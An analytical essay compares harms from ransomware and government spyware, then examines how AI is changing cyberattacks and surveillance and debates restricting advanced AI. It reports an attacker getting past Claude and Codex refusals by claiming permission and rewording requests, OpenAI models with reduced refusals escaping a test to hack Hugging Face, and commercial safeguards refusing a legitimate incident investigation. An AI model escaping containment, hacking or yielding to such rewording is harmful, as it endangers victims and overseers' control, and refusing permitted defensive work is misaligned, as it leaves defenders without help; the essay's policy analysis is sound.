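Hala Ahed Deeb, a Jordanian human rights lawyer targeted with Pegasus, said, "When your privacy is violated, you feel violated, naked, and with no dignity." People who think of rights as limits on what a government may do would say that no benefit to others could justify hacking her phone. The philosophers' puzzles about lives and fingers mostly concern whom to help when we can't help everyone, but a government that hacks a critic is doing the harm itself.

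This is a good reason to forbid such hacking, but it doesn't show that the victims of repression suffer more than the victims of crime. Criminals violate rights too. In 2023, a ransomware gang attacked schools in Minneapolis and published reports about individual pupils that described sexual assaults and domestic violence. A government also has a duty to protect those children, and it can fail in that duty even if it does no hacking itself.

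Closed tools may also prevent serious harm. If police use spyware to stop a bombing, the comparison should count the lives they save, just as it should count the attacks that penetration testers prevent with open tools. The model leaves out both benefits, and there are no reliable figures for either.

The benefits of spyware are a reason not to ban it outright, since a ban would also take it away from police who have a warrant for a terrorism suspect's phone. But they don't excuse spying on a rector or a journalist's widow, because the police could have pursued the suspect without doing that. The benefits could offset the abuses only if the two were inseparable.

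### The case against a general ranking

The harm from either kind of tool varies greatly between countries. In El Salvador, Pegasus infected the phones of 35 journalists and members of civil society between July 2020 and November 2021, while they were reporting on subjects such as the government's negotiations with the gang MS-13. In a country of about six million people, that could be a large part of the independent press. The same number of infections in the United States would be a scandal, but most newsrooms would continue their work.

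The harm from ransomware can be just as uneven. MacColl and colleagues interviewed someone from a developing country where an attack had shut down the customs system. Imports and exports stopped, fruit rotted at the docks and goods ran short. A richer country with working backups and several ways to clear its cargo might have got through the same attack with a few days of delays.

The harm also depends on the victim's position. Ebtisam Al-Saegh, a Bahraini human rights defender, began to wear her veil even when she was alone at home because she feared someone was watching through her phone. Cardillo and colleagues cite rights groups that consider the harm to women particularly severe. No average value of s could represent both the harm to her and the harm to a minister who changes phones and carries on as before.

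The Coruna thefts and the Syrian hacking campaigns showed that neither closed nor open hacking tools have one typical harm. Anyone who ranks the two by harm has to decide which cases to treat as typical.

Which harm is worse depends on the country, but a conditional ranking can still help someone decide how to spend a budget. Repression is probably the greater danger where the government has bought spyware, the courts are weak and a few reporters do most of the investigating. Ransomware is probably the greater danger where judges can check what the police do with spyware and hospitals run on old, badly protected computers. Local people can test these judgements by finding out, for example, whether a hospital has ever restored its systems from a backup.

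The legitimate benefits also depend on local conditions. Penetration-testing tools do more good where organisations have staff who can act on the results, and spyware does more good where someone independent decides whom the police may target. The same tool could therefore do net good in one country and net harm in another.

This position has the best support of the three, mainly because the other two depend on values for d, a and c that nobody has. Even so, one of the two harms may well be much worse than the other worldwide, and we may be unable to tell which.

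Better data would help, but probably more with crime than with repression. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) recommends that the United States strengthen its rules for reporting cyber incidents and make one federal body responsible for publishing figures on the harm. Companies know when ransomware has hit them, so a law can make them report it. Most people with spyware on their phones don't know it is there, and the agencies that do know have strong reasons not to disclose it.

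## How has AI changed each kind of harm?

AI has eased a limit on each kind of harm. Criminals who rob companies need to know how to break in, and must do the work themselves or pay someone else to do it. Security agencies can buy the means to break in, but their officers still have to read what they collect. The evidence is much better for crime, because companies report break-ins and investigators sometimes recover the attackers' instructions to AI models, while governments don't disclose most of what they do with AI.

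### Less skill and labour for crime

In the clearest case of AI replacing skill, one attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude Code and Codex are commercial AI agents, programs in which a model runs commands and carries out long tasks. OALABS, a group of security researchers, obtained the records of more than 1,000 of his sessions with the two agents. His instructions were often vague, but Claude worked out which services were exposed, wrote the exploits and collected the data.

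He was careless. He ran the agents on someone else's server, and the owner found his files and gave them to the researchers. He had also asked Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name, education and location. OALABS believes he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

AI helped less with the rest of his business. The models estimated what the stolen data was worth and eventually suggested ways to profit from it, but he still had to extort and launder the money. The records contain no sign that he made any money.

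He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer the strongest models by the time OALABS published. He could now get the same results with a free model on his own computer, Uren argues. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) make this plausible. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, got as far as Opus 4.5 in simulated attacks on company networks. On short hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it.

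AI also lets one person attack many organisations at once. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) describes attackers who also installed programs on shopping sites to copy customers' card details. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn, an open-source AI penetration-testing framework, got access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations they targeted.

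#### How much has crime grown?

On 24 November 2026 Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It blamed attackers' use of frameworks like Cairn, which were written for security testers, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks exploit old weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those the agency has seen. The frameworks search more exhaustively than people do and cost little to run, so a forgotten password or an unprotected server that nobody noticed for years is now much more likely to be found.

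Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had said experts weren't yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because attackers can break into more organisations through old weaknesses without using the new flaws.

The most striking numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports don't establish how many. One break-in at a company that stores data for others can also produce many reports. Researchers have documented some AI attacks in Japan, including a campaign with 44 agents described in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses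 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

A public database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 177 attacks with reported or credibly suspected AI use in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI did part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177, up from 13 of the 80. Across all years, it ran the attack on its own in only 25 of 289 cases. The compilers warn that they count published reports, and that interest in AI attacks has grown along with the attacks. The database therefore can't be used to calculate a reliable growth rate, but together with the NCSC's observations and the Japanese figures, it leaves little doubt that the increase is real.

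### The tests on a hardened network

Most of these attacks hit organisations with obvious weaknesses. To test AI against a better-protected one, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary research company. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no weak route deliberately left for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

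| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The five hours in Constantin's title is the time of the fastest single run. Without human help, the models formed and tested theories about the network and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its simulations before. As recently as April, it had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

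In the tests, these models took over a network despite its secure design and automated controls. But nobody was monitoring Zero Energy or responding to the attack, so the models had no need to hide, and the tests don't show that they would succeed where people are watching. The NCSC finds that current AI attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may be quieter.

A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no passwords but began roughly where an attacker would be after getting into one machine. The results are therefore better evidence about spreading through a network than about entering it. Criminals can often buy initial access cheaply, but cheap access to a well-protected company is rare.

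The simulated network had no cloud systems or real employees and was smaller than most corporate networks. That gave the models less to search, but also fewer mistakes to exploit and nobody to trick. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking help in the public versions, so an ordinary customer couldn't simply repeat the test. The institute calls its results "a floor" on what the models can do.

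Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's tests. If that gap holds, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability could become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

### Less time to read what surveillance collects

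The Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza says Pegasus operators took 85,000 of his messages. An officer who spent five seconds on each would need about 118 hours, or three working weeks, to read them. If the roughly 500 people targeted in Poland each had as many messages, one officer would need more than 30 years to read them all.

A language model can do that reading for very little money. Brejza's messages would be about two million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost about $46 for 100 million tokens of simulated hacking. At that rate, reading his messages would cost about a dollar, and reading those of all 500 people would cost less than $500. The real price might be several times higher because the work is different, but any government could still afford it. The model could also translate the messages, pick out names and meetings,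 and answer an officer's questions about them.

AI changes surveillance most where a government already has more data than its staff can use, such as intercepted calls, the contents of seized phones and purchased location records. It has less effect on how many phones a Pegasus customer can infect, which depends on the licence and on working exploits.

Exploits may become easier to find too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and devices, where the model found zero-days. Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A government that can't write its own zero-click exploit today might be able to with such a model, though none is publicly known to have done so.

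Using AI to read people's messages can also produce many false suspects. If a system read the messages of a million people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them as dangerous, the police would have 10,000 innocent people to investigate. Checking each case would take much of the labour that the system had saved. If officers don't check, people may lose jobs or go to prison because a model misclassified a joke.

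### What governments are known to have done

Police already use AI to read seized phones. In 2025 Cellebrite, whose equipment Serbian and Russian authorities had used against activists, added a feature that summarises chats and audio from a suspect's phone. The company said police in Pennsylvania had used it to translate and summarise conversations while investigating parcel thefts. This case doesn't show that any government has used the feature on critics, but the feature would save police just as much work on a student organiser's phone.

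The best-documented case of AI being applied to intercepted data involves Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In March 2025 the *Guardian* and its Israeli partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was training a language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations. It was unclear whether the unit was using the model yet. Sources said the unit already used simpler AI tools to sort intercepted material, and one said such tools made it possible to track human rights activists as well as people planning attacks.

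That August the same outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Some sources said officers had used the material to blackmail people or justify detaining them. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. By then the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere. The mass interception is well supported, but the claims about blackmail and detention depend on anonymous sources, and it isn't clear how much AI contributed to any particular arrest.

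OpenAI has found several attempts to use ChatGPT for Chinese surveillance. In February 2025 it banned accounts whose users were promoting and debugging a tool that supposedly monitored protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. In October it banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and other people the authorities considered high-risk. These cases show that people wanted such systems and worked on them, but not that the systems ever operated.

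An OpenAI report from February 2026 comes closer to proven repression. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against dissidents abroad. The progress reports described operators who posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident and forged court documents to get another's social media account removed. OpenAI matched some of the descriptions to real activity online. ChatGPT's known role was mostly to make the campaign's paperwork easier. Most of the harassment still took human labour, and the campaign apparently employed hundreds of people.

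There are documented cases of governments using AI on seized and intercepted data, and of officials using it in work that supported repression. But there is no good evidence of how many more people governments now watch because AI can read that data for them. The Chinese studies of cameras and facial recognition measured an older kind of AI, which identifies people but does not interpret what they say.

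Schneier and Sanders argue in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that AI could also help rulers by replacing officials. A leader who wants to change what a bureaucracy does needs thousands of officials to cooperate, but can simply give an AI system new instructions. If AI replaced the officials who carry out surveillance, there would be fewer people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and Schneier and Sanders also expect organisers and outsiders to use AI to gain power.

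### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department argued over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses its products.

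Much of the disagreement was about what the law already allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population at once. A promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent this if the law was written before anyone could read so much data.

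On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. After criticism, it added wording to the agreement that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts during the litigation but able to work with other agencies.

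Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about which uses of Claude would be permitted in future, so their dispute is not evidence that the Pentagon had used it to spy on Americans. The dispute shows that an AI company can refuse a surveillance use, and that a government may then punish the company and find another supplier. Anthropic's refusal offered little protection to dissidents or journalists outside the United States, because the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

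### Who uses closed and open models?

Criminals and governments both use closed and open models. The attacker in the OALABS case used copies of Claude, a closed commercial model, that he had apparently stolen from other people. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports, citing research by Cisco's Talos security group, that hackers of all skill levels rely mostly on closed models.

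That finding probably exaggerates the role of closed models. Cisco Talos collected logs that attackers left behind while using applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it was likely to find users of closed models. Check Point Research (2026) found criminals on forums advising one another to run open models themselves, because no company can then monitor their use. Criminals who follow this advice are less likely to appear in research.

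States use closed commercial models for hacking too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code to try to hack roughly thirty targets, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Some independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic hadn't published technical evidence they could check. Even if Anthropic is right, this was foreign espionage rather than a government spying on its critics.

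Governments can also build surveillance tools on open-weight models. OpenAI's investigators believed that the protest-monitoring tool they discovered in February 2025 ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. If so, its developers used a closed model to improve the software and an open one to run it.

A secretive police force and a careful criminal have the same reason to run an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody else can see their requests or cut them off. The developer of a closed model can do both, which is why so many of the known cases involve closed models. A government may also be able to get a closed model through a private contract whose terms the public never sees.

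### What AI gives defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. In early November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. Major companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). AISI spent two weeks using AI models to examine a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

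These gains reach organisations at different speeds. A software maker can use AI to find a flaw and write the fix, but every hospital and small company still has to install it. The NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have been in software for years, according to The Record. Organisations without technical staff may fall further behind, because attackers can study each published fix to find the flaw it repairs. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

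Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team asked Claude to analyse records of the attack, but Claude's safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. The team instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes.

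Journalists and activists benefit when AI helps Apple or Google fix a flaw spyware depends on. Phones can install these fixes automatically, so they protect even people who have no security staff and don't know that anyone is targeting them. But the fixes don't protect messages an agency has already collected, and AI can now search those messages years after an officer would have stopped reading them.

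## Does the comparison support keeping advanced AI in few hands?

Keeping the strongest AI models in few hands makes it harder for criminals and terrorists to use them, but does nothing to stop misuse by the few who hold them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people who talk about "AI misuse" often confuse two dangers. One is that weak actors gain destructive power, such as a terrorist group becoming able to make a biological weapon. The other is that people who are already powerful gain far more control over everyone else, such as a president using AI to stay in office illegally.

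Criminals with open hacking tools are a mild version of the weak actor, and governments with spyware are a mild version of the strong one, so the history of hacking tools is relevant to both dangers.

### Why refusals and security don't restrain the holder

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data. These measures restrict customers but not the developer, which can make a version that doesn't refuse. Developers already do this for testing. According to fdaudens, in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, OpenAI had reduced refusals in the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 so that it could measure their full hacking ability.

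Computer security is similarly limited, because it can keep out spies and thieves who want to copy a model, but not a general or chief executive who has permission to use it. Shlegeris worries that companies will work on refusals and security, present this as a solution to misuse in general, and neglect the danger from powerful people. He suggests more transparency about what AI companies are doing, which would make it harder for a small group to plot unnoticed.

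One reader replied that refusals can also restrain the people who control an AI. A chief executive who wanted help with a coup would need the version without refusals, and the company could require several people to approve access. This only works if the ordinary version is hard to trick, because the chief executive will use it every day. But the reader conceded that neither refusals nor internal security would do much to stop officials from watching more dissidents, since that looks like an agency's normal work. Most documented spyware abuse is of this kind.

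Another reader pointed out that a government could take control of the AI itself. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic for refusing certain uses was a milder case. A company that moved abroad to escape such control would only come under another government's power, so the remedy would have to be political.

### The case for restriction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument for restriction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials. With so many people able to destroy a city, someone would do it, even though almost nobody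 wants to.

A simple formula shows why the number of people matters:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

N is the number of people who could use the weapon, q is the chance that each of them uses it in a given year, and P is the chance that at least one does. If q is one in a million, P is about 0.01 percent a year when 100 people have the weapon and about 63 percent when a million do.

Bostrom's remedy is much stronger policing and global governance. In the most extreme version he considers, everyone wears a device that constantly records what they do. He presents this as a possible response to an unproven danger and accepts that it could help a tyrant. Containing weak actors who gain new power might therefore mean making strong actors more powerful.

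*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons* applies similar reasoning to AI. Training a model with a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, so a government that lets dangerous abilities spread would later have to police more people, and more intrusively. Deterrence becomes less reliable as more people have the weapon. Defence may also fail, because attackers can choose a threat that nobody prepared for, or release two pandemics at once. The essay concludes that a central authority, probably the American and Chinese governments, has to control the most dangerous abilities before they spread. Other people could still use AI for purposes such as medicine once the authority had blocked the dangerous uses.

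The essay also argues that most people might do well under such a monopoly. If AI makes goods extremely cheap, even slightly generous rulers could afford to give everyone a comfortable life.

A reader replies that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that ordinary people gained political influence when they became able to threaten their rulers, as when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. On this view, cheap weapons that are hard to defend against are good for the public. That may be true of muskets, but a plague would kill ordinary people as well as their rulers. The reader's doubt that rulers with nothing to fear will be generous is better supported, since spyware customers have rarely shown much restraint when nobody could punish them.

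The case for restriction is strongest for a cheap weapon that kills very many people and leaves no good defence. Ordinary hacking is cheap, but defenders can fix software flaws and restore files from backups.

### The case for wide access

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, contrasts two ideas of a safe future. In a "singleton" world, trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI that keeps everyone safe. In a "plural" world, almost everyone has powerful AI, and people can defend themselves and keep one another in check. Naam prefers the plural world because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He puts the burden of proof on people who want a singleton.

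OpenAI's models have escaped from a test and hacked a real company, so fear of runaway AI no longer rests only on thought experiments. One of Naam's readers also objects that a diversity of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons wouldn't make anyone safer. Naam's historical examples include the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, none of which would let one person kill a million others. These examples show that societies can withstand a great deal of misuse, but not that societies can withstand any amount of it.

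*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains how AI could remove a limit on power that has always existed. Large projects need many workers, who have to be persuaded that the project is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. If AI could do the work, a small group could carry out a project that almost everyone else thought was wrong.

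Hadshar describes several ways this could lead to extreme concentration of power. Leaders could use AI soldiers to stage a coup, or developers could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. A company could become so rich that governments depended on it. People who rely on biased AI advisers might not notice what was happening in time to resist.

She also considers the argument that concentration could make the world safer. A single developer would have no rival to race against and so no reason to skimp on safety, and a terrorist couldn't get dangerous abilities that only one actor had. She replies that the struggle to become that single actor could make everyone more reckless, and that regulation, international coordination and technical safeguards could reduce the same risks. Nor does she find it compelling that a ruler whose power was completely secure would have no practical reason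 to silence critics. Even if that were true, rulers would first go through a period when they had powerful AI but could still lose office, which is when they have most reason to spy on the opposition.

Hadshar favours wide access to the best AI where this is safe, but she doesn't want developers to publish everything. Where wide access isn't safe, she wants several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors, to have access so that no single actor is far ahead.

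In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving. She worried about future systems that could do most or all human work. AI has improved a great deal since then, but it still can't run an army or a civil service by itself. Her case, like Bostrom's, is therefore a forecast. Spyware is evidence for the weaker claim that officials often abuse a secret power when nobody outside can check them.

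### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should put most of their effort into resilience, so that society can withstand misuse even when dangerous capabilities spread. They call resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that nonproliferation, or keeping advanced AI in few hands, is brittle "because it relies on a single chokepoint". If one developer publishes a comparable model, or a thief copies a restricted one, the protection fails for everyone. A resilience measure such as keeping offline backups, by contrast, protects a hospital whichever program an intruder uses.

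Part of the argument is that a model often lacks the information to determine what its work is for. The same persuasive email could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password. The recipient's email provider can see where the message came from and how many other people received it, so it is often better placed to stop the attack.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) groups such measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding staff contact details from criminals or by threatening punishment. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. The paper argues that these measures should complement restrictions, not replace them.

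Resilience is hard to achieve in practice because thousands of organisations have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, partly because it is easier to justify intervening against a few AI companies than changing society at large.

It also works better against crime than against repression. A health ministry has good reason to help hospitals recover from ransomware, but a government that spies on its critics has little reason to fund a laboratory that would find its spyware. Critics can still get some protection from phone makers, foreign courts and groups such as Citizen Lab, because these don't depend on the government spying on them.

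### How long can a restriction last?

Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". In June 2026 he argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He is right about ordinary hacking, since open-weight models can already do much of it. But the latest closed models can do more, and how long a restriction can keep those extra capabilities from bad actors depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

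In July 2026 AISI estimated that closed models led open ones in hacking by four to seven months. The newest estimate is from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the best closed models. The two groups use different tests, so the estimates don't show that the gap has grown since July.

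The gap can look different on individual tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them in a test of developing exploits. Epoch's estimate is a better guide to the overall gap because it combines several tests.

Even half a year can be valuable if the newest models are much more capable than the previous ones. Makers of important software can use the closed models during that time to find and fix flaws. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was still "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

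Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer". She agrees with opponents of nonproliferation that dangerous abilities will spread, but criticises those who stop there, because the danger remains. She proposes using the time before an ability becomes widely available to prepare for it. She thinks something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

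The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can act. The web browser Firefox can update itself within weeks, but even that may be too slow. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could study the public code of security fixes that had not yet reached users and turn it into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast but still longer than the current six-month gap. Six months is therefore enough to fix many software flaws, but far too little to prepare for an engineered pandemic unless preparations have already begun.

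The gap also depends on what a few developers choose to publish. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, but by mid-October Epoch listed it as open-weight. If Z.ai and its main rivals stopped publishing their strongest models, the gap would probably widen. Restriction is therefore less hopeless than Uren suggests, but it would require cooperation between American and Chinese companies or governments.

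### Where the comparison with hacking tools breaks down

About 100 governments have bought commercial intrusion tools, so secrecy hasn't kept those tools in few hands. But secrecy works differently for AI, because a developer can decide separately who gets a model's parameters and who gets to use the model. Anthropic keeps Fable's parameters secret but lets almost anyone pay to use it, whereas NSO keeps Pegasus secret and sells it only to governments.

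The record of spyware is evidence against selling a powerful tool to governments and leaving them to supervise themselves, but it offers little evidence against letting the public use a closed model that runs on the developer's computers.

#### Monitoring by the company

An AI company can read what its customers ask for and cut them off. NSO has the same power over Pegasus customers, but the abuses continued. That power stops abuse only if the company can recognise the abuse and is willing to lose the customer.

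Recognising abuse is difficult. Uren reports that in more than 1,000 sessions with the man who hacked at least 14 companies, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the usage rules and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The attacker said he had permission to test the systems and reworded his requests until they worked. A police officer who asked a model to summarise a student's seized messages would be even harder to catch, because the officer could be working on a genuine criminal case.

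Monitoring also creates records that a government might want. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic to these models and warns that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely related. The records could help catch a hacker, but a government that obtained them could also learn what a journalist had been asking about. The journalist can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on their own computer, but a criminal can avoid monitoring in the same way.

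#### Officials who can refuse

Spyware makes police officers more effective but doesn't replace them. Someone still has to arrest a ruler's critics, and the ruler's power depends on people being willing to do it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. The security forces were ready to stop them but held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

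Like Schneier and Sanders, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, fears that AI could remove this protection. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen*, he imagines a government replacing tax officials with AI systems that wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to go after its political opponents. If governments did this widely, the harm could be much worse than anything spyware has caused. The spyware record therefore probably understates the danger of letting a few people control advanced AI.

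#### Attacks that could kill millions

The danger from weak actors is also greater than the ransomware record suggests. One engineered pandemic could kill far more people than attacks on American hospitals have, even if the estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients is a hundred times too low. A one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people would mean an average of 10,000 deaths a year. The probability and death toll in this example are invented, and nobody knows the true probability, but they show why a long record of tolerable cybercrime can't rule out the case for restriction.

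An attacker also needs more than information to make a biological weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and tried but failed to make such weapons in the 1990s. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. AI might have helped the sect correct its scientific mistakes, but members would still have had to obtain materials and do the laboratory work without getting caught.

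Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, at least in the long run, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and could give small organisations round-the-clock security staff. He is less sure about biology, where he would restrict advice to allow time for better defences, such as early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

This is a good reason to restrict some abilities more than others. A developer could let most customers look for software flaws while refusing nearly everyone detailed help with dangerous viruses. That is harder with an open-weight model because users can often remove its refusals. The developer would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

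The history of hacking tools has no precedent for the worst possible outcome of open access, a mass-casualty attack, or of restricted access, a government that no longer needs willing officials. The first is a reason to restrict the most capable AI and the second is a reason not to, so this history can't settle how many people should have it. It does give good reason to doubt that selling a tool only to governments makes it safe.

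### What restrictions cost defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how rules meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and spread to other systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened.

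Commercial models didn't help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, and an analysis that would usually have taken days took hours. Running the model on the company's own machines also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones" (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026). He also said that open models let a company work during an attack "without asking anyone's permission" (Fortune, *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and stated that the incident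 "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

That caution is sensible, since this was one incident at an unusually capable company. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it also has a commercial interest in people using them. A small hospital might have neither the computers to run GLM-5.2 nor anyone who could interpret the results. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos says Delangue overstates the value of open models for defence, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

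The attack also came from OpenAI's own models rather than from a criminal using an open one, so restricting public access could not have prevented it. The safeguards on commercial models then hindered the victim, Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI said it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which places fewer restrictions on approved defenders. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, it might not have needed another model.

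Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, drew a similar lesson in the AsiaOne report. He would keep the safeguards but replace uniform refusals with different levels of access for different users. This would help defenders who apply in advance, but one who discovers an intruder before applying would still need an open model or very quick approval.

### Arrangements in between

Developers have options besides publishing a model or locking it away. The main options differ in how they deal with each of Shlegeris's two dangers.

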